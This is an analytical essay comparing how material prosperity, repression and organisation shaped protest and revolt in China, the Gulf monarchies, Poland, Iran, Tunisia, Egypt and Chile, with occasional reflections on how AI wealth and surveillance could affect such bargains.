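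In 2020 researchers studied attitudes to protest in China using list experiments, which ask sensitive questions indirectly. When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest said they were afraid of the consequences, but the list experiments suggested that fear kept about 40% of all respondents from protesting. Many people in China may therefore be satisfied with much of what the government does and also too frightened to object to the rest.

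Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes exaggerated their trust in government, while people with low incomes did not. They had predicted this, partly because the well-off have more to lose if the authorities punish them. Rising living standards could therefore make people both more content and more afraid, and both would appear as satisfaction in surveys that use direct questions.

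### Protest and police technology in China

Protest is common in China, but nobody seriously threatens the central government. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor recorded 16,845 acts of protest or dissent between June 2022 and September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *中國「異見」遍地開花* (吳, 2026). Workers led 44% of the protests in the latest quarter and homeowners 27%. Most of these people were asking local officials and companies to keep promises to pay wages, finish homes or compensate them for land. Directing complaints at local targets protects the central government, which many people see as on their side.

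The total for July to September 2026 was 948, a third lower than a year earlier. Freedom House links the drop to tighter censorship, so the number of protests may not have fallen. Civicus Monitor's *China* classes the country's civic space as "closed" and reports that the authorities quickly repress protests. In November 2022 demonstrations against Covid controls spread to many cities, and some protesters called on Xi Jinping, the country's leader, to resign. The police detained participants, but the government also dropped most of the controls within weeks, a mix of force and concessions that it has often used.

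Some of that force now relies on AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the facial-recognition study Carvalho cites, combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records. Police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition systems in the quarter after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, about 18 extra events in a prefecture, led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with a quarterly average of 1.7.

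Places with frequent unrest might have bought facial recognition systems anyway, so Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that depended on the weather. People are less likely to gather in a thunderstorm, for example. This approach showed an even larger effect on purchases. They also used weather to test whether the systems worked. Weather that usually encouraged unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Similar technology bought by public banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference.

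Agencies that bought more of these systems later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is an early sign that machines can replace some of the people a government needs to control the public. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and their data end in 2020, before today's much more capable systems arrived. More recent evidence describes what officials are buying or planning but not how well it works. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) summarises a study of police tenders in Tibet, which found that the authorities had deployed fleets of drones for "stability maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest. The same organisation's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Hong Kong's plans for an AI-powered "City Brain".

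### Oil money and the rentier state

The economists Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory behind the Gulf monarchies' bargain in *The Rentier State* (1987). By Beblawi's definition, a rentier state's income comes from abroad and goes directly to the government, and few of the country's people help to generate it. A ruler who needs taxes has to bargain with taxpayers, but one with oil income, or perhaps AI profits, can give people jobs and services and ask only that they stay out of politics.

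The political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he adjusted for income and for having a largely Muslim population. He found some support for three explanations. Only one involved a bargain with the public, in which oil governments taxed little and spent heavily. The others were that these governments could afford stronger security forces, and that oil wealth did not bring the changes in education and work that usually make people more politically active.

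In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they became more dependent on oil. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil did have this effect, but only from about 1980, after governments had taken control of the industry from foreign companies. Before then, much of the profit went abroad. If they are right, the political effect of AI wealth may depend on whether governments or private companies receive it.

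Most citizens of the oil monarchies are not poor. In 2011 income per head was over $20,000 in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain and far higher in Kuwait and Qatar. Citizens paid no personal income tax and received free schooling and healthcare, cheap fuel and help with housing. About two-thirds of employed Saudis worked for the state. Still, press reports at the time estimated that two to four million of the roughly 19 million Saudis lived on less than about $530 a month. Migrant workers, who outnumber citizens in several of these countries, were never part of the material bargain. They often earn very little and can be deported if they protest.

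Oil does not buy quiet everywhere. Soto and Makdisi (2023), in *A Model of Political Uprisings*, note that income from natural resources is about twice as high in countries with conflict as in those without it, although several resource-rich countries have stayed peaceful. In their model, a ruler can offer people money, offer policies they want, or make revolt more costly through repression. If people valued every extra unit of money equally, they would accept the ruler's offer when

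*S* + *v* ≥ *p*(*R* + *V*) − *m*.

Here *S* is the money they receive and *v* is what the ruler's policies are worth to them. If they revolt, they succeed with probability *p*. If they succeed, they take all the oil income *R* and choose their own policies, which are worth *V* to them. They lose *m* by revolting, whether or not they succeed.

Suppose *R* is 100, *V* is 40, *m* is 10 and a revolt has a 30% chance of success. The right-hand side is then 32. A group that already gets policies worth 25 to it will stay quiet for a payment of 7, while a group the ruler shuts out (*v* = 0) will need 32. If the ruler spends enough on the police to raise *m* to 42, even the excluded group will stay quiet without payment. In the full model, extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so buying off a grievance about rights becomes harder as people get richer.

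In their model, Soto and Makdisi also assume that people care more about their share of the ruler's income than about the amount they receive, and that people have to guess how large that income is. This is plausible in a monarchy that keeps its accounts secret, but Soto and Makdisi did not observe it.

### Saudi Arabia and Bahrain in 2011

Early in 2011, protesters overthrew the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and rulers in the Gulf tried to stop the unrest from spreading. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $37 billion of new benefits in February and another $93 billion in March. Together the packages were worth almost $7,000 per Saudi citizen, spread over several years. They included 500,000 homes, a bonus of two months' pay for state employees, unemployment benefits and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police.

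Activists had called for a "day of rage" on 11 March, but hardly anyone turned up in Riyadh. The king had announced only the first package by then, so the whole $130 billion, part of which went on hiring more police, can't explain the low turnout. The interior ministry had also banned all demonstrations, senior clerics had condemned them as un-Islamic, and police filled the streets. Protests did break out in the Eastern Province, where many of the country's Shia minority live, and continued on and off for about two years. Security forces killed around twenty people.

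Bahrain's king also offered money, promising every family 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) on 11 February. Protests began three days later, and at their height more than 100,000 people marched in a country with about 570,000 citizens. On 10 March the other Gulf monarchies pledged $10 billion to Bahrain over ten years. That was about $17,500 per citizen, more than twice the Saudi package per head, but the protesters stayed. Four days later about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived, and Bahrain's own forces soon cleared the protesters' camp at the capital's Pearl Roundabout.

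The two countries differed mainly in who had been left out. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia, but the royal family is Sunni and had largely kept Shia out of the army and police while recruiting Sunnis from abroad. Bahrain's Shia therefore shared a grievance, and they had mosques and political societies through which to organise and enough people to fill a small capital. In Saudi Arabia, Shia make up only about 10–15% of citizens and live mostly in one region, which made it easier for the government to isolate them and present protest as a sectarian plot. Excluded Shia protested in both countries, despite the money. This fits Cederman and his colleagues' finding that inequality between groups is more dangerous than inequality between individuals.

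The political scientist Justin Gengler surveyed Bahraini households in 2009, before the uprising, and reported in *Group Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (2015) that people's sect predicted their political views better than their economic situation did. Bahrain's soldiers and police, some of them recruited abroad, also had little in common with the crowds they faced, so they were less likely to refuse orders. A ruler with autonomous weapons would not need to recruit foreigners to get the same result.

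Money did not always keep richer citizens out of politics either. In January 2011 Kuwait's ruler gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and promised more than a year of free basic food. That November, protesters angry about corruption stormed the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned. The following year tens of thousands of people marched against a change to the voting rules. The protesters were among the wealthiest citizens in the world, and many worked for the state. But Kuwait had an elected parliament and a tradition of open argument, so protest was safer there than in Saudi Arabia. Few of the marchers wanted to remove the monarchy.

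The Saudi government later made its bargain less generous. After oil prices fell, it cut state employees' allowances in 2016 but restored them within seven months. It introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, without major protests. Over the same years it opened cinemas and let women drive, but it also made speaking out more dangerous by jailing critics, including some of the women who had campaigned for the right to drive.

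### Goods, hope or fear

Hungarians seem to have stayed quiet more because they were powerless than because they were satisfied. The quiet lasted through a decade of stagnant wages and ended soon after it became doubtful that the Soviet Union would use force. But families had kept up their consumption by taking second jobs, and the government had kept up its own by borrowing, so Hungarians did not feel the full slump until after 1989.

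In China, belief that effort is rewarded has more than halved, but no national revolt has followed. Hope of advancement may have helped to keep people content during the boom, but the government has so far managed without much of it. The economy has kept growing, though. *Chinese Economist’s Inequality Warning Challenges Beijing’s ‘Common Prosperity’ Push*, published by NTD, an outlet hostile to the Chinese government, quotes a Chinese economist who put annual growth at about 5% and recent income gains among the poor at under 2%. China has not had a long fall in living standards since 1989, so nobody knows whether the quiet would survive one.

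The clearest evidence comes from Bahrain, where the government and its allies tried money, which failed, and then force, which worked, all within about five weeks. However, the people who refused the money belonged to a group the state had shut out for generations, and they had just watched two presidents fall. Their refusal shows that late payments may not satisfy people with a strong political grievance. It is much weaker evidence about people who have received generous payments all their lives and feel that the state is theirs, as many Sunni citizens of the Gulf do.

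The effects of goods and fear cannot be fully separated in any of these cases, because the rulers used both at once. In the formula above, a larger payment and harsher repression have the same result. An autocracy that relied on goods alone and never punished anyone would be hard to find.

The goods can also make punishment more effective. A Hungarian who signed a petition could lose a passport or a career. After the uprising in Bahrain, an independent commission found that public and private employers had dismissed more than 4,000 people, many of them for taking part in protests or strikes. People who depended on the state for a job or a home had more to lose by opposing it than people who had received nothing. A universal income paid from AI profits could give those in control the same power over everyone, if they were free to stop an individual's payments.

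## Countries where revolt followed a stalled boom: Poland and Iran

Poland, like Hungary, borrowed from the West to raise living standards, and Iran, like the Gulf monarchies, relied on oil. Both countries boomed in the early 1970s and stalled later in the decade. By 1981 the shah of Iran had lost his throne and communist Poland had a free trade union with about ten million members. The order of events in both countries only partly fits Davies's J-curve, in which long gains end in a sharp reversal.

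### Poland's borrowed boom

On 12 December 1970 Poland's communist government announced steep food price rises. Workers in the Baltic shipyards went on strike, crowds burned party buildings, and soldiers and police killed about 45 people. The party replaced its leader, Władysław Gomułka, with Edward Gierek, a former miner. Gierek kept the price rises until February 1971, when he cancelled them after textile workers in Łódź, most of them women, also went on strike. Workers had now seen that strikes could bring down a leader and reverse a policy.

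Gierek borrowed heavily from Western banks and governments to buy modern machinery, and planned to repay the loans by exporting what it made. According to Country Studies' *Gomulka and Gierek*, this immediately raised living standards and expectations. Official figures show real wages growing about 7% a year from 1971 to 1975, or about 40% in total. Annual meat consumption rose from 53 to 70 kilograms per person, and the number of private cars more than doubled. PanEur1970s, a research project at the European University Institute, calls these years a "belle époque" of Polish socialism.

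But Gierek had frozen food prices to prevent unrest. As wages rose, people could afford more meat than the shops had to sell, so queues grew even though people were eating more. In June 1976 the government tried again to raise food prices, including an average increase of 69% for meat. Strikes broke out the next day, rioters in Radom set fire to the party headquarters, and the government withdrew the increases within 24 hours. The police beat and jailed many of the strikers. Intellectuals then founded the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) to pay for lawyers and support the prisoners' families.

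Exports also fell short. Colin Barker, a British Marxist writing in 1982, notes that the prime minister's target required exports to grow about 12% a year, but they grew only 5% in 1976 and 8% in 1977. Poland's debt in western currencies grew from around $1 billion in 1970 to about $25 billion in 1980. Official real wages grew only about 2% a year in the second half of the 1970s and fell slightly in 1978. Nuti, in *Poland Economic Collapse and Socialist Renewal*, reports that national income shrank by 2.3% in 1979 and 5.4% in 1980.

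### From higher pay to free unions

On 1 July 1980 the government quietly moved better cuts of meat into shops that charged higher prices. Workers struck at one factory after another, and managers settled by raising pay. KOR passed on news of each settlement, which encouraged workers elsewhere to strike too.

Workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk went on strike on 14 August, after managers sacked Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator and union activist. They demanded her reinstatement and that of Lech Wałęsa, an electrician dismissed earlier, as well as higher pay and a monument to the workers killed in 1970. Two days later the managers conceded most of this, and Wałęsa declared the strike over. Delegates from smaller workplaces protested that the authorities would crush them if the shipyard workers gave up, so the remaining strikers stayed.

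Their enlarged committee drew up 21 demands. The first was for trade unions independent of the party and employers, and the second was for the right to strike. A general pay rise came eighth, and the list also included better meat supplies. This order made practical sense because the government could cancel out a pay rise by raising prices again, but a union would let workers defend what they had won. The strikers were trying to solve the commitment problem, much as the public does in Acemoglu and Robinson's models when it gets the vote.

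The historian Aleksandra Komornicka (2024) contrasts the strikers of 1970, who wanted the government to cancel price rises, with those of 1980, who had the backing of dissident organisations and also demanded respect for human rights. This slightly overstates the difference, because strikers in Szczecin had already asked for independent unions in 1970. But by 1980 workers had allies who could help them organise. Activists had founded a small illegal union on the coast in 1978. In June 1979 millions of people turned out to see the Polish pope, John Paul II, and church volunteers kept the crowds in order. As in Kuran's account of hidden discontent, people could see for the first time how many others shared their views.

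The government accepted free unions on 31 August, and the party removed Gierek within a week. Strike committees from around the country then formed a single union, Solidarity. By 1981 it had about ten million members in a country of 36 million, including roughly a million members of the ruling party. Its main demand was for a union independent of the party, which no increase in consumption could have satisfied. An independent union that large threatened the party's monopoly on power. In December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law, interned thousands of activists and sent troops to break the strikes.

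### Four price rises

Poland's government raised food prices four times in twelve years, which makes the country unusually good for testing the J-curve.

| Price rise | What had happened to living standards | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Slow growth in wages for years | Strikes and riots; the leader fell |
| June 1976 | Five years of very fast growth, still continuing | Strikes and riots; the government backed down in a day |
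| July 1980 | Fast growth, then near-stagnation | Strikes across the country, then Solidarity |
| February 1982 | Severe shortages | Little open resistance under martial law |

Only the strikes of 1980 fit Davies's theory well, and even they came after wages had levelled off rather than fallen sharply. If workers had come to expect raises of 7% a year, their pay in 1980 was about a fifth below what they expected, although it was higher than in 1975. No boom preceded the protests of 1970, and those of 1976 came near the peak of one. In all three cases, the government had raised food prices for everyone on a particular day, so people knew whom to blame and had a specific decision to oppose.

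The price rises of February 1982 were far larger than any of the others, and real wages fell by about a quarter that year. Jaruzelski still stayed in power for most of the decade, though by Davies's reasoning this should have been the most dangerous moment. Poles were quiet because they were powerless. Strikes returned in 1988, and in June 1989 Solidarity won nearly all the seats it was allowed to contest.

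Solidarity's rise also came before the worst of the slump. Nuti, writing in 1981, expected that by December consumption per head would have fallen by a third in three years. Most of that decline came after the Gdańsk strike and so can't have caused it. The turmoil that followed the strike probably contributed to the decline.

### Iran's oil boom and the cutbacks

Iran had been growing fast for a decade before oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74. Esfahani and Pesaran (2008) calculate in *Iranian Economy in Twentieth Century* that income per head rose by 8% a year between 1963 and 1976, about as fast as in China's later boom. It peaked in 1976 at roughly 64% of the average for twelve Western European countries. Well over a third of that income came from oil exports, though, so a typical household lived much less comfortably than these figures suggest.

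Iran's oil revenue rose from nearly $5 billion in 1973 to more than $20 billion in 1977, according to Ervand Abrahamian's *Structural Causes of the Iranian Revolution* (1980). The shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, spent the new money on industry and weapons faster than the economy could absorb it. The historian Nikki Keddie, in *Iranian Revolutions in Comparative Perspective* (1983), describes the results as rapid inflation, shortages of housing and consumer goods, and a rush of villagers to the cities.

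Iran's government blamed shopkeepers for the inflation. From 1975 to 1977 it sent inspectors into the bazaars, the traditional centres of trade and small workshops, and fined or jailed thousands of merchants for profiteering. Mazaheri (2006) argues in *State Repression in the Iranian Bazaar, 1975–1977* that this increased support for revolution well beyond the merchants, because the bazaar had close ties to the middle and lower classes.

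Construction began to decline in early 1976. In August 1977 a new prime minister, Jamshid Amuzegar, cut spending further to bring down inflation. Unemployment soared, especially among people who had recently moved to the cities, and the clergy lost some of their government payments.

Historians disagree about Iran's oil income. Keddie writes that it fell after 1975, which is hard to reconcile with Abrahamian's figure for 1977. The journalist Robert Graham, in *Iran: The Illusion of Power* (1979), reports that a world recession reduced output by almost 12% in 1975. Most likely, income in dollars soon recovered but bought less after inflation, while the shah had committed to spending that required continued growth.

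### From petitions to revolution

In 1977 lawyers, writers and other professionals began circulating open letters asking for democratic rights. In January 1978 a newspaper printed an attack on Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric whom the shah had exiled in 1964. Seminary students protested in the shrine city of Qom, and security forces killed several people. Mourners gathered forty days later, as is customary, and more deaths led to more gatherings. In September soldiers killed dozens of demonstrators in Tehran.

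Strikes spread that autumn. The government offered large pay rises, but many strikers went on to demand an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners, in another shift from pay to politics. *Reasons to Revolt*, a study of Iran's oil workers, argues that these workers knew how much power they had to disrupt the economy. By the end of December the country was producing too little oil to meet even its own needs. The shah left on 16 January 1979, Khomeini returned two weeks later, and on 11 February the army declared itself neutral.

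### Disputes over the downturn

Keddie thinks Davies's J-curve matches Iran's experience in the 1970s. The sociologist Charles Kurzman objects in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004) that other oil exporters had slumps without revolutions, and that the cutbacks hit unskilled building workers hardest, while the first protesters were mostly professionals, students and merchants. Abrahamian's *Iran Between Two Revolutions* dates middle-class protest from May 1977, some three months before Amuzegar took office, and has workers joining only in June 1978. Many farming villages never joined. *Farmer–Herder Villages and the Revolution* describes them as unresponsive to Khomeini's message and apparently loyal to the shah, although Iranian agriculture had been in decline.

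Seminary students in Qom had also protested in June 1975, and security forces had forcibly suppressed them, but hardly anyone elsewhere responded. In *The Qum Protests and the Coming of the Iranian Revolution* (2003), Kurzman compared mid-1975 with early 1978 to find out why the second protest spread. He found little difference in the state of the economy or in how much opposition the shah allowed. The opposition, however, had reorganised during 1977, and Khomeini's supporters in particular had become optimistic about what they could achieve.

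The comparison doesn't rule out an economic cause. Oil sales were already weak in the summer of 1975, so both protests came when the economy was struggling, and by 1978 people had been disappointed for longer. The downturn may also have mattered more for the later strikes than for the first protests. But Kurzman's evidence undermines the simplest version of Davies's theory, in which the people who lose most rebel first.

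An earlier slump in Iran also suggests that organisation mattered. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Economy ix. In the Pahlavi Period* describes a late-1950s boom that ended in recession. Unskilled building workers' real wages fell by 2.4% a year between 1960 and 1963, and bazaar merchants suffered too. Mass demonstrations followed in June 1963, with Khomeini as their best-known leader, but the army crushed them and the shah ruled for another fifteen years. By 1978 Khomeini's followers had built a national network of mosques and neighbourhood religious groups, which the protesters of 1963 lacked.

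### Religion, repression and the crowd

The revolution also did not fit Theda Skocpol's earlier theory that governments fall when foreign pressure breaks them and peasants revolt. The shah had lost no war, and the revolt was urban. According to *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran* (2014), the case led her to give ideas and culture more weight. Religion provided the mourning ceremonies that kept the protests going and a leader whom the shah could not buy off.

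Kurzman doubts that religious feeling was enough. Endeavors (2008), the research magazine of the University of North Carolina, describes more than a hundred interviews he conducted with Iranians in Istanbul, starting in 1989. One man, who called himself religious "but not blindly religious", had skipped a demonstration to go on a family picnic. Self-described fanatics admitted running away when the security forces arrived. Khomeini called for a general rebellion in 1977, but few responded, and senior clerics at first kept his supporters from organising in the mosques.

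Many of the people Kurzman interviewed remembered the size of the crowds. One had gone out only to watch, saw how many people were there and joined in. *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004) compares two predictions about what happens as a movement grows. People might leave the risk to others, as Tullock expected, or they might join because a large crowd is safer and more likely to win. The Iranian interviews support the second prediction, as do surveys of protesters in the Netherlands, West Germany and East Germany. The tendency to leave the risk to others may therefore weaken once a revolt is under way, though it remains a serious obstacle at the start.

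Once the shah looked weak, people also pretended to support the opposition. Some shopkeepers put Khomeini's picture in their windows because they feared that young revolutionaries would otherwise break the glass. American intelligence also misjudged the mood. In the autumn of 1978, the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the shah to remain in power for another ten years.

In Kuran's model, inflation, repression and unemployment can make a cascade more likely by lowering many people's thresholds at once, even though nobody can predict which small event will start it. Kurzman therefore goes too far in concluding that no explanation of the revolution can be fully convincing. His reason is that any explanation implies that people could have seen it coming, and those involved could not.

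The shah's weaknesses also helped the crowds grow. In *The improbable revolt*, a review of Kurzman's book, Shusha Guppy faults Kurzman for leaving out that the army lacked crowd-control equipment and that cancer had made the shah even more indecisive. Soldiers had to choose between shooting people and letting them pass, and the shah wavered between the two. Jaruzelski, by contrast, planned his crackdown for months and arrested Solidarity's leaders in a single night.

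### Debt, oil and who controlled the income

Debt made Poland's bargain fragile, because lenders could end it. By 1980 Poland owed about $700 per person in western currencies. Hungary owed more, about $840, but had no revolt. Hungary kept its shops better stocked and raised prices more gradually. Memories of 1956 may also have made Hungarians more cautious, while Polish workers remembered winning in 1970 and 1976.

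Poland couldn't solve its debt problem just by consuming less. Komornicka calculates that loans for consumption made up only about a quarter of the debt by 1980, and the rest had gone into industry. Many factories depended on Western parts, so cutting imports to save dollars stopped production of the goods whose sale was supposed to repay the loans.

Oil gave the shah income without borrowing, but that income was volatile and had to be spread across a large population. In 1977 it came to about $600 for each of Iran's 34 million people. Saudi Arabia earned considerably more from oil and had about a quarter as many people, so it could spend far more on each person and still save for bad years. Relying on a single source of income is less dangerous for a ruler who treats part of a boom as temporary, but the shah had treated all of it as permanent.

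Both governments also depended on workers who could cut off their income. Iran's oil workers did so by striking, and Poland's shipyards and mines earned much of its foreign currency. AI profits could be as volatile as oil revenue, and a government that had promised steady payments from them could face the shah's choice between inflation and cutbacks. Perhaps, though, no workers would be able to cut off that government's income by striking.

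### If growth had continued

Poland might well have avoided the strikes of July 1980 if its exports had met their targets, since the government would have had less need to raise prices. Large strikes were rare between the spring of 1971 and June 1976, when wages were rising fastest. But frozen prices would still have caused shortages, and there would still have been no monument to the people killed in the 1970 protests. Faster growth would probably have delayed a confrontation and made it smaller, without ending workers' desire for independent unions.

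The boom had caused much of the trouble in Iran. Continuing to spend at the pace of 1974 would have meant more inflation, higher rents and more villagers arriving in cities that couldn't house them, as Olson's theory of rapid growth implies. Abrahamian argues that development won the shah little support, partly because he had cut the traditional classes' remaining links with the political establishment. Slower but steadier growth might have kept many building workers out of the demonstrations of late 1978. It would have done much less to stop the lawyers, writers and seminary students who had started protesting earlier, because their complaints were mainly about how the shah ruled.

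## Countries where unrest came while the economy grew: Tunisia, Egypt, Chile and Bangladesh

In Poland and Iran, growth had faltered before people revolted. In Tunisia, Egypt, Chile and Bangladesh, the economy was still growing when mass protests began. Only the cases where that growth reached ordinary households contradict the idea that rising consumption keeps people quiet. It reached them in Tunisia and Chile, but probably not in Egypt. In Bangladesh, wages were falling after years of real gains by the time students began protesting.

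### Growth in Tunisia and Egypt

On 17 December 2010, Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread from the poor interior to the capital, and police shot demonstrators. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had ruled for 23 years, promised 300,000 new jobs on 10 January 2011 and cheaper bread, milk and sugar on 13 January. He fled the country the next day. Egyptians began mass protests on 25 January, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February after almost 30 years in power. More than 300 people died in the Tunisian uprising and over 800 in the Egyptian one.

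Few outsiders had expected the unrest. Gallup notes that Tunisia had just climbed from 40th to 32nd in the World Economic Forum's ranking of competitive economies. *Eruptions of Popular Anger*, a World Bank study (Ianchovichina, 2018), compares the national figures with household surveys from before the uprisings. The table adds Gallup's life ratings, reported in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains* (Clifton and Morales) and in HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose*. Gallup counts people as "thriving" if they place their present and future lives high on a ladder from 0 to 10.

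| | Tunisia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP, yearly average before the uprisings | about 4.5% | about 6% |
| Growth in household consumption per person, yearly | +2.9% (2005–10) | −2.7% (2004–09) |
| Poorest 40% | +5.1% | −4.0% |
| Middle 40% | +2.4% | −1.6% |
| Richest 20% | −5.4% | −1.5% |
| Share of people living on under $2 a day | 8.0% to 4.6% | 19.0% to 28.6% |
| Share of people thriving | 24% (2008) to 14% (2010) | 29% (2005) to 12% (2010) |

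Tunisia is harder to explain if rising living standards keep a country politically stable. Average consumption was rising and poverty was falling, yet people rated their lives much worse. The figures for separate income groups are rough because the surveys did not follow the same households over time, and the steep fall in consumption they show among the biggest spenders is hard to reconcile with a rising average. Still, most Tunisians were probably not getting poorer.

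In Egypt, most households seem not to have benefited from the growth. Household consumption rose by about 8% between 2000 and 2009 in the national accounts but fell by about 8% in surveys. Both could be partly right if much of the gain went to rich people, whom surveys often miss. HuffPost cites Pew surveys in which the share of Egyptians who called the economy good fell from 53% in 2007 to 20% in 2010. The respondents may have judged the economy more accurately than the economists who relied on GDP.

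Measured inequality was falling in both countries. It is usually measured with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 100 if one person has everything. Based on household surveys, the index for spending in urban Egypt was 36 in 2008–09. Ianchovichina and two colleagues used house prices to estimate how much the richest people really spent, which raised the figure to 47, so Egypt was less equal than the surveys had suggested. The correction covers a single year, so it can't show whether inequality was rising.

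### A bargain that stopped delivering

Ianchovichina blames a broken "social contract", by which she means something close to the material bargain. Since independence, Arab governments had offered public jobs, free schooling and healthcare, and cheap food and fuel. In return, they expected citizens to stay out of politics and put up with some corruption. By the 2000s the governments could no longer afford this, and they slowed hiring just as a large and better-educated generation was looking for work.

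Private firms did not make up for the missing jobs. Almost all the jobs Tunisia's private sector created were in new one-person firms, and ten years later 95% of these firms had closed or failed to grow. Larger firms with political connections made it harder for them to grow. Companies owned by Ben Ali's family employed under 2% of wage workers but earned about 16% of the country's net profits, partly because regulations kept out competitors in industries such as telecommunications and transport. People across the region complained that getting a good job depended on *wasta*, or connections.

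Free public services had also deteriorated. Doctors in Egypt's public clinics were absent about a third of the time, and 70% of Egyptian pupils had private tutoring. When a family starts paying a tutor because the school has stopped teaching properly, its measured consumption rises even though the child learns no more than before. This may explain part of Tunisia's apparent gain. Consumption figures could mislead an AI-rich government in the same way if people had to buy things they used to get free.

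In *Unhappy Development*, Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues (2018) gave that name to the combination of progress and falling satisfaction. They used Gallup surveys from 2009 and 2010 to see which complaints went with low life ratings in the region. Ianchovichina, one of the team, reports that people unhappy with their standard of living rated their lives 1.24 points lower than others did. The gap was 0.28 points for people who thought corruption was widespread and 0.22 for those who thought hard work did not pay off. Dissatisfaction with personal freedom made no difference once the researchers had adjusted for the other complaints.

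She infers that people who have accepted a material bargain complain about living conditions first, and demand political change only when the benefits run short. That is plausible, but the survey can't show which complaint came first, because gloomy people tend to answer every question negatively. When the Arab Barometer survey later asked people in the region why the uprisings had happened, 64% mentioned the economy, 64% corruption and 42% political freedom.

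Ianchovichina also describes the middle class as squeezed. This description fits Egypt better than Tunisia, where the middle group's consumption was still growing. According to Clifton and Morales, Tunisians' ratings of their own lives also fell at similar rates in every income group. Still, the typical protester across the region was middle class, as well as young, educated, urban, single and male.

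Egypt's generals announced on 31 January that they would not use force against the protesters, and Tunisia's army also declined to save Ben Ali. The gains in freedom that followed did not last. Egypt's army took power in 2013, and Tunisia was a democracy until its elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament in 2021.

### Thirty pesos in Chile

Chile was already a democracy in October 2019, when Santiago's metro raised its peak fare by 30 pesos, about four US cents. School students jumped the turnstiles in protest and urged others to do the same. On 18 October arsonists set some 20 stations on fire, and President Sebastián Piñera declared a state of emergency and put soldiers on the streets. He suspended the fare rise the next day, but then said the country was "at war against a powerful enemy". On 22 October he offered higher basic pensions and a guaranteed minimum income. Three days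 later about 1.2 million people marched in Santiago.

The protesters' best-known slogan was that it was not about 30 pesos but about 30 years, meaning the years since General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship ended in 1990. Most Chileans had become much better off in that time. The economist Sebastian Edwards wrote for VoxEU a few weeks into the protests that Chile, once one of the poorest of the Latin American countries he compared, had come to have the highest income per head among them. Its Gini index had fallen from 56 to 46 between 2000 and 2016. The official poverty rate fell from 29% in 2006 to under 9% in 2017.

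Growth in Chile had slowed, however. Income per head grew by more than 3% a year during a long boom in the price of copper, Chile's main export, but by only about 1% a year after 2013. By 2019, people who had expected the boom to continue would have had incomes roughly a tenth lower than they expected. Chileans' ratings of their own lives had also slipped over the same period, though they were still among the highest in Latin America. This was a mild disappointment by the standards of Davies's J-curve, and growth had slowed more sharply in other countries in the region.

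### Four explanations for the Chilean protests

Inequality is the most popular explanation. Chile's was high for a rich country, but Brazil, Colombia and Mexico were all more unequal. *Revisiting the Chilean Social Uprising*, by Joignant and Garrido-Vergara, reviews eight books about the protests. In one, the Chilean writer Carlos Peña objects that if inequality were enough to cause revolt, Latin America, Africa and India would never be at peace. Chileans may also have become less tolerant of inequality. In international surveys, they perceived slightly less of it in 2019 than in 2009 but thought a fair society would have much less still. Edwards, however, cites surveys in which people thought inequality had greatly increased.

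Peña emphasises unmet expectations. Young Chileans grew up believing that effort and a degree would bring success, then found that degrees were worth less because so many people had one. Fred Hirsch had described the same problem with positional goods. Chileans had also been promised private pensions that would replace a large share of their wages, but on average the pensions replaced about 30%.

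Others blame the cost of essential services. Private companies ran much of Chile's healthcare, schooling and pension system, so a family that had left poverty could still fall into serious debt after one illness. Edwards argues that the market reforms had worked well for a very poor country but no longer suited a growing middle class that felt vulnerable.

The last explanation is unequal treatment. The students who jumped the turnstiles said rich people, including the president, avoided taxes, so everyone else could avoid fares. In 2018 a court had ordered two businessmen convicted of tax fraud to attend ethics classes instead of going to prison. The sociologist Kathya Araujo, whose interviews Joignant and Garrido-Vergara discuss, found that people had come to expect equal respect from a democracy but kept meeting privilege and contempt. On this view, higher incomes might have added to the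 anger, because people who could now afford the same things as the elite noticed more often that others still treated them as inferior.

Joignant and Garrido-Vergara complain that most of the books offer little evidence for such claims. These books attribute the protests to "the neoliberal model" without explaining why someone who had never demonstrated joined in that month. Because people in the uprising complained about nearly everything, almost any grievance seems to explain it.

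Bargain, Jara and Rivera, in *Social gaps, perceived inequality and protests*, tested several explanations at once, using a survey of the same Chileans before and after the protests began. A quarter of respondents had taken part, and about four-fifths of those had not protested in the previous few years. Protesters tended to be young, educated and from the middle or upper-middle class.

The study's main focus was the "social gap", the difference between people's actual status and where they place themselves. A woman whose income puts her in the eighth of ten income groups, but who ranks herself fourth on a ten-step ladder, has a gap of four. People whose gap was one standard deviation above average in 2018 were four to six percentage points more likely to protest in 2019, when 29% of the working-age sample protested. Anger about the cost of living, anger about inequality and concern about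 corruption also predicted protest. People's opinion of public services did not clearly predict it.

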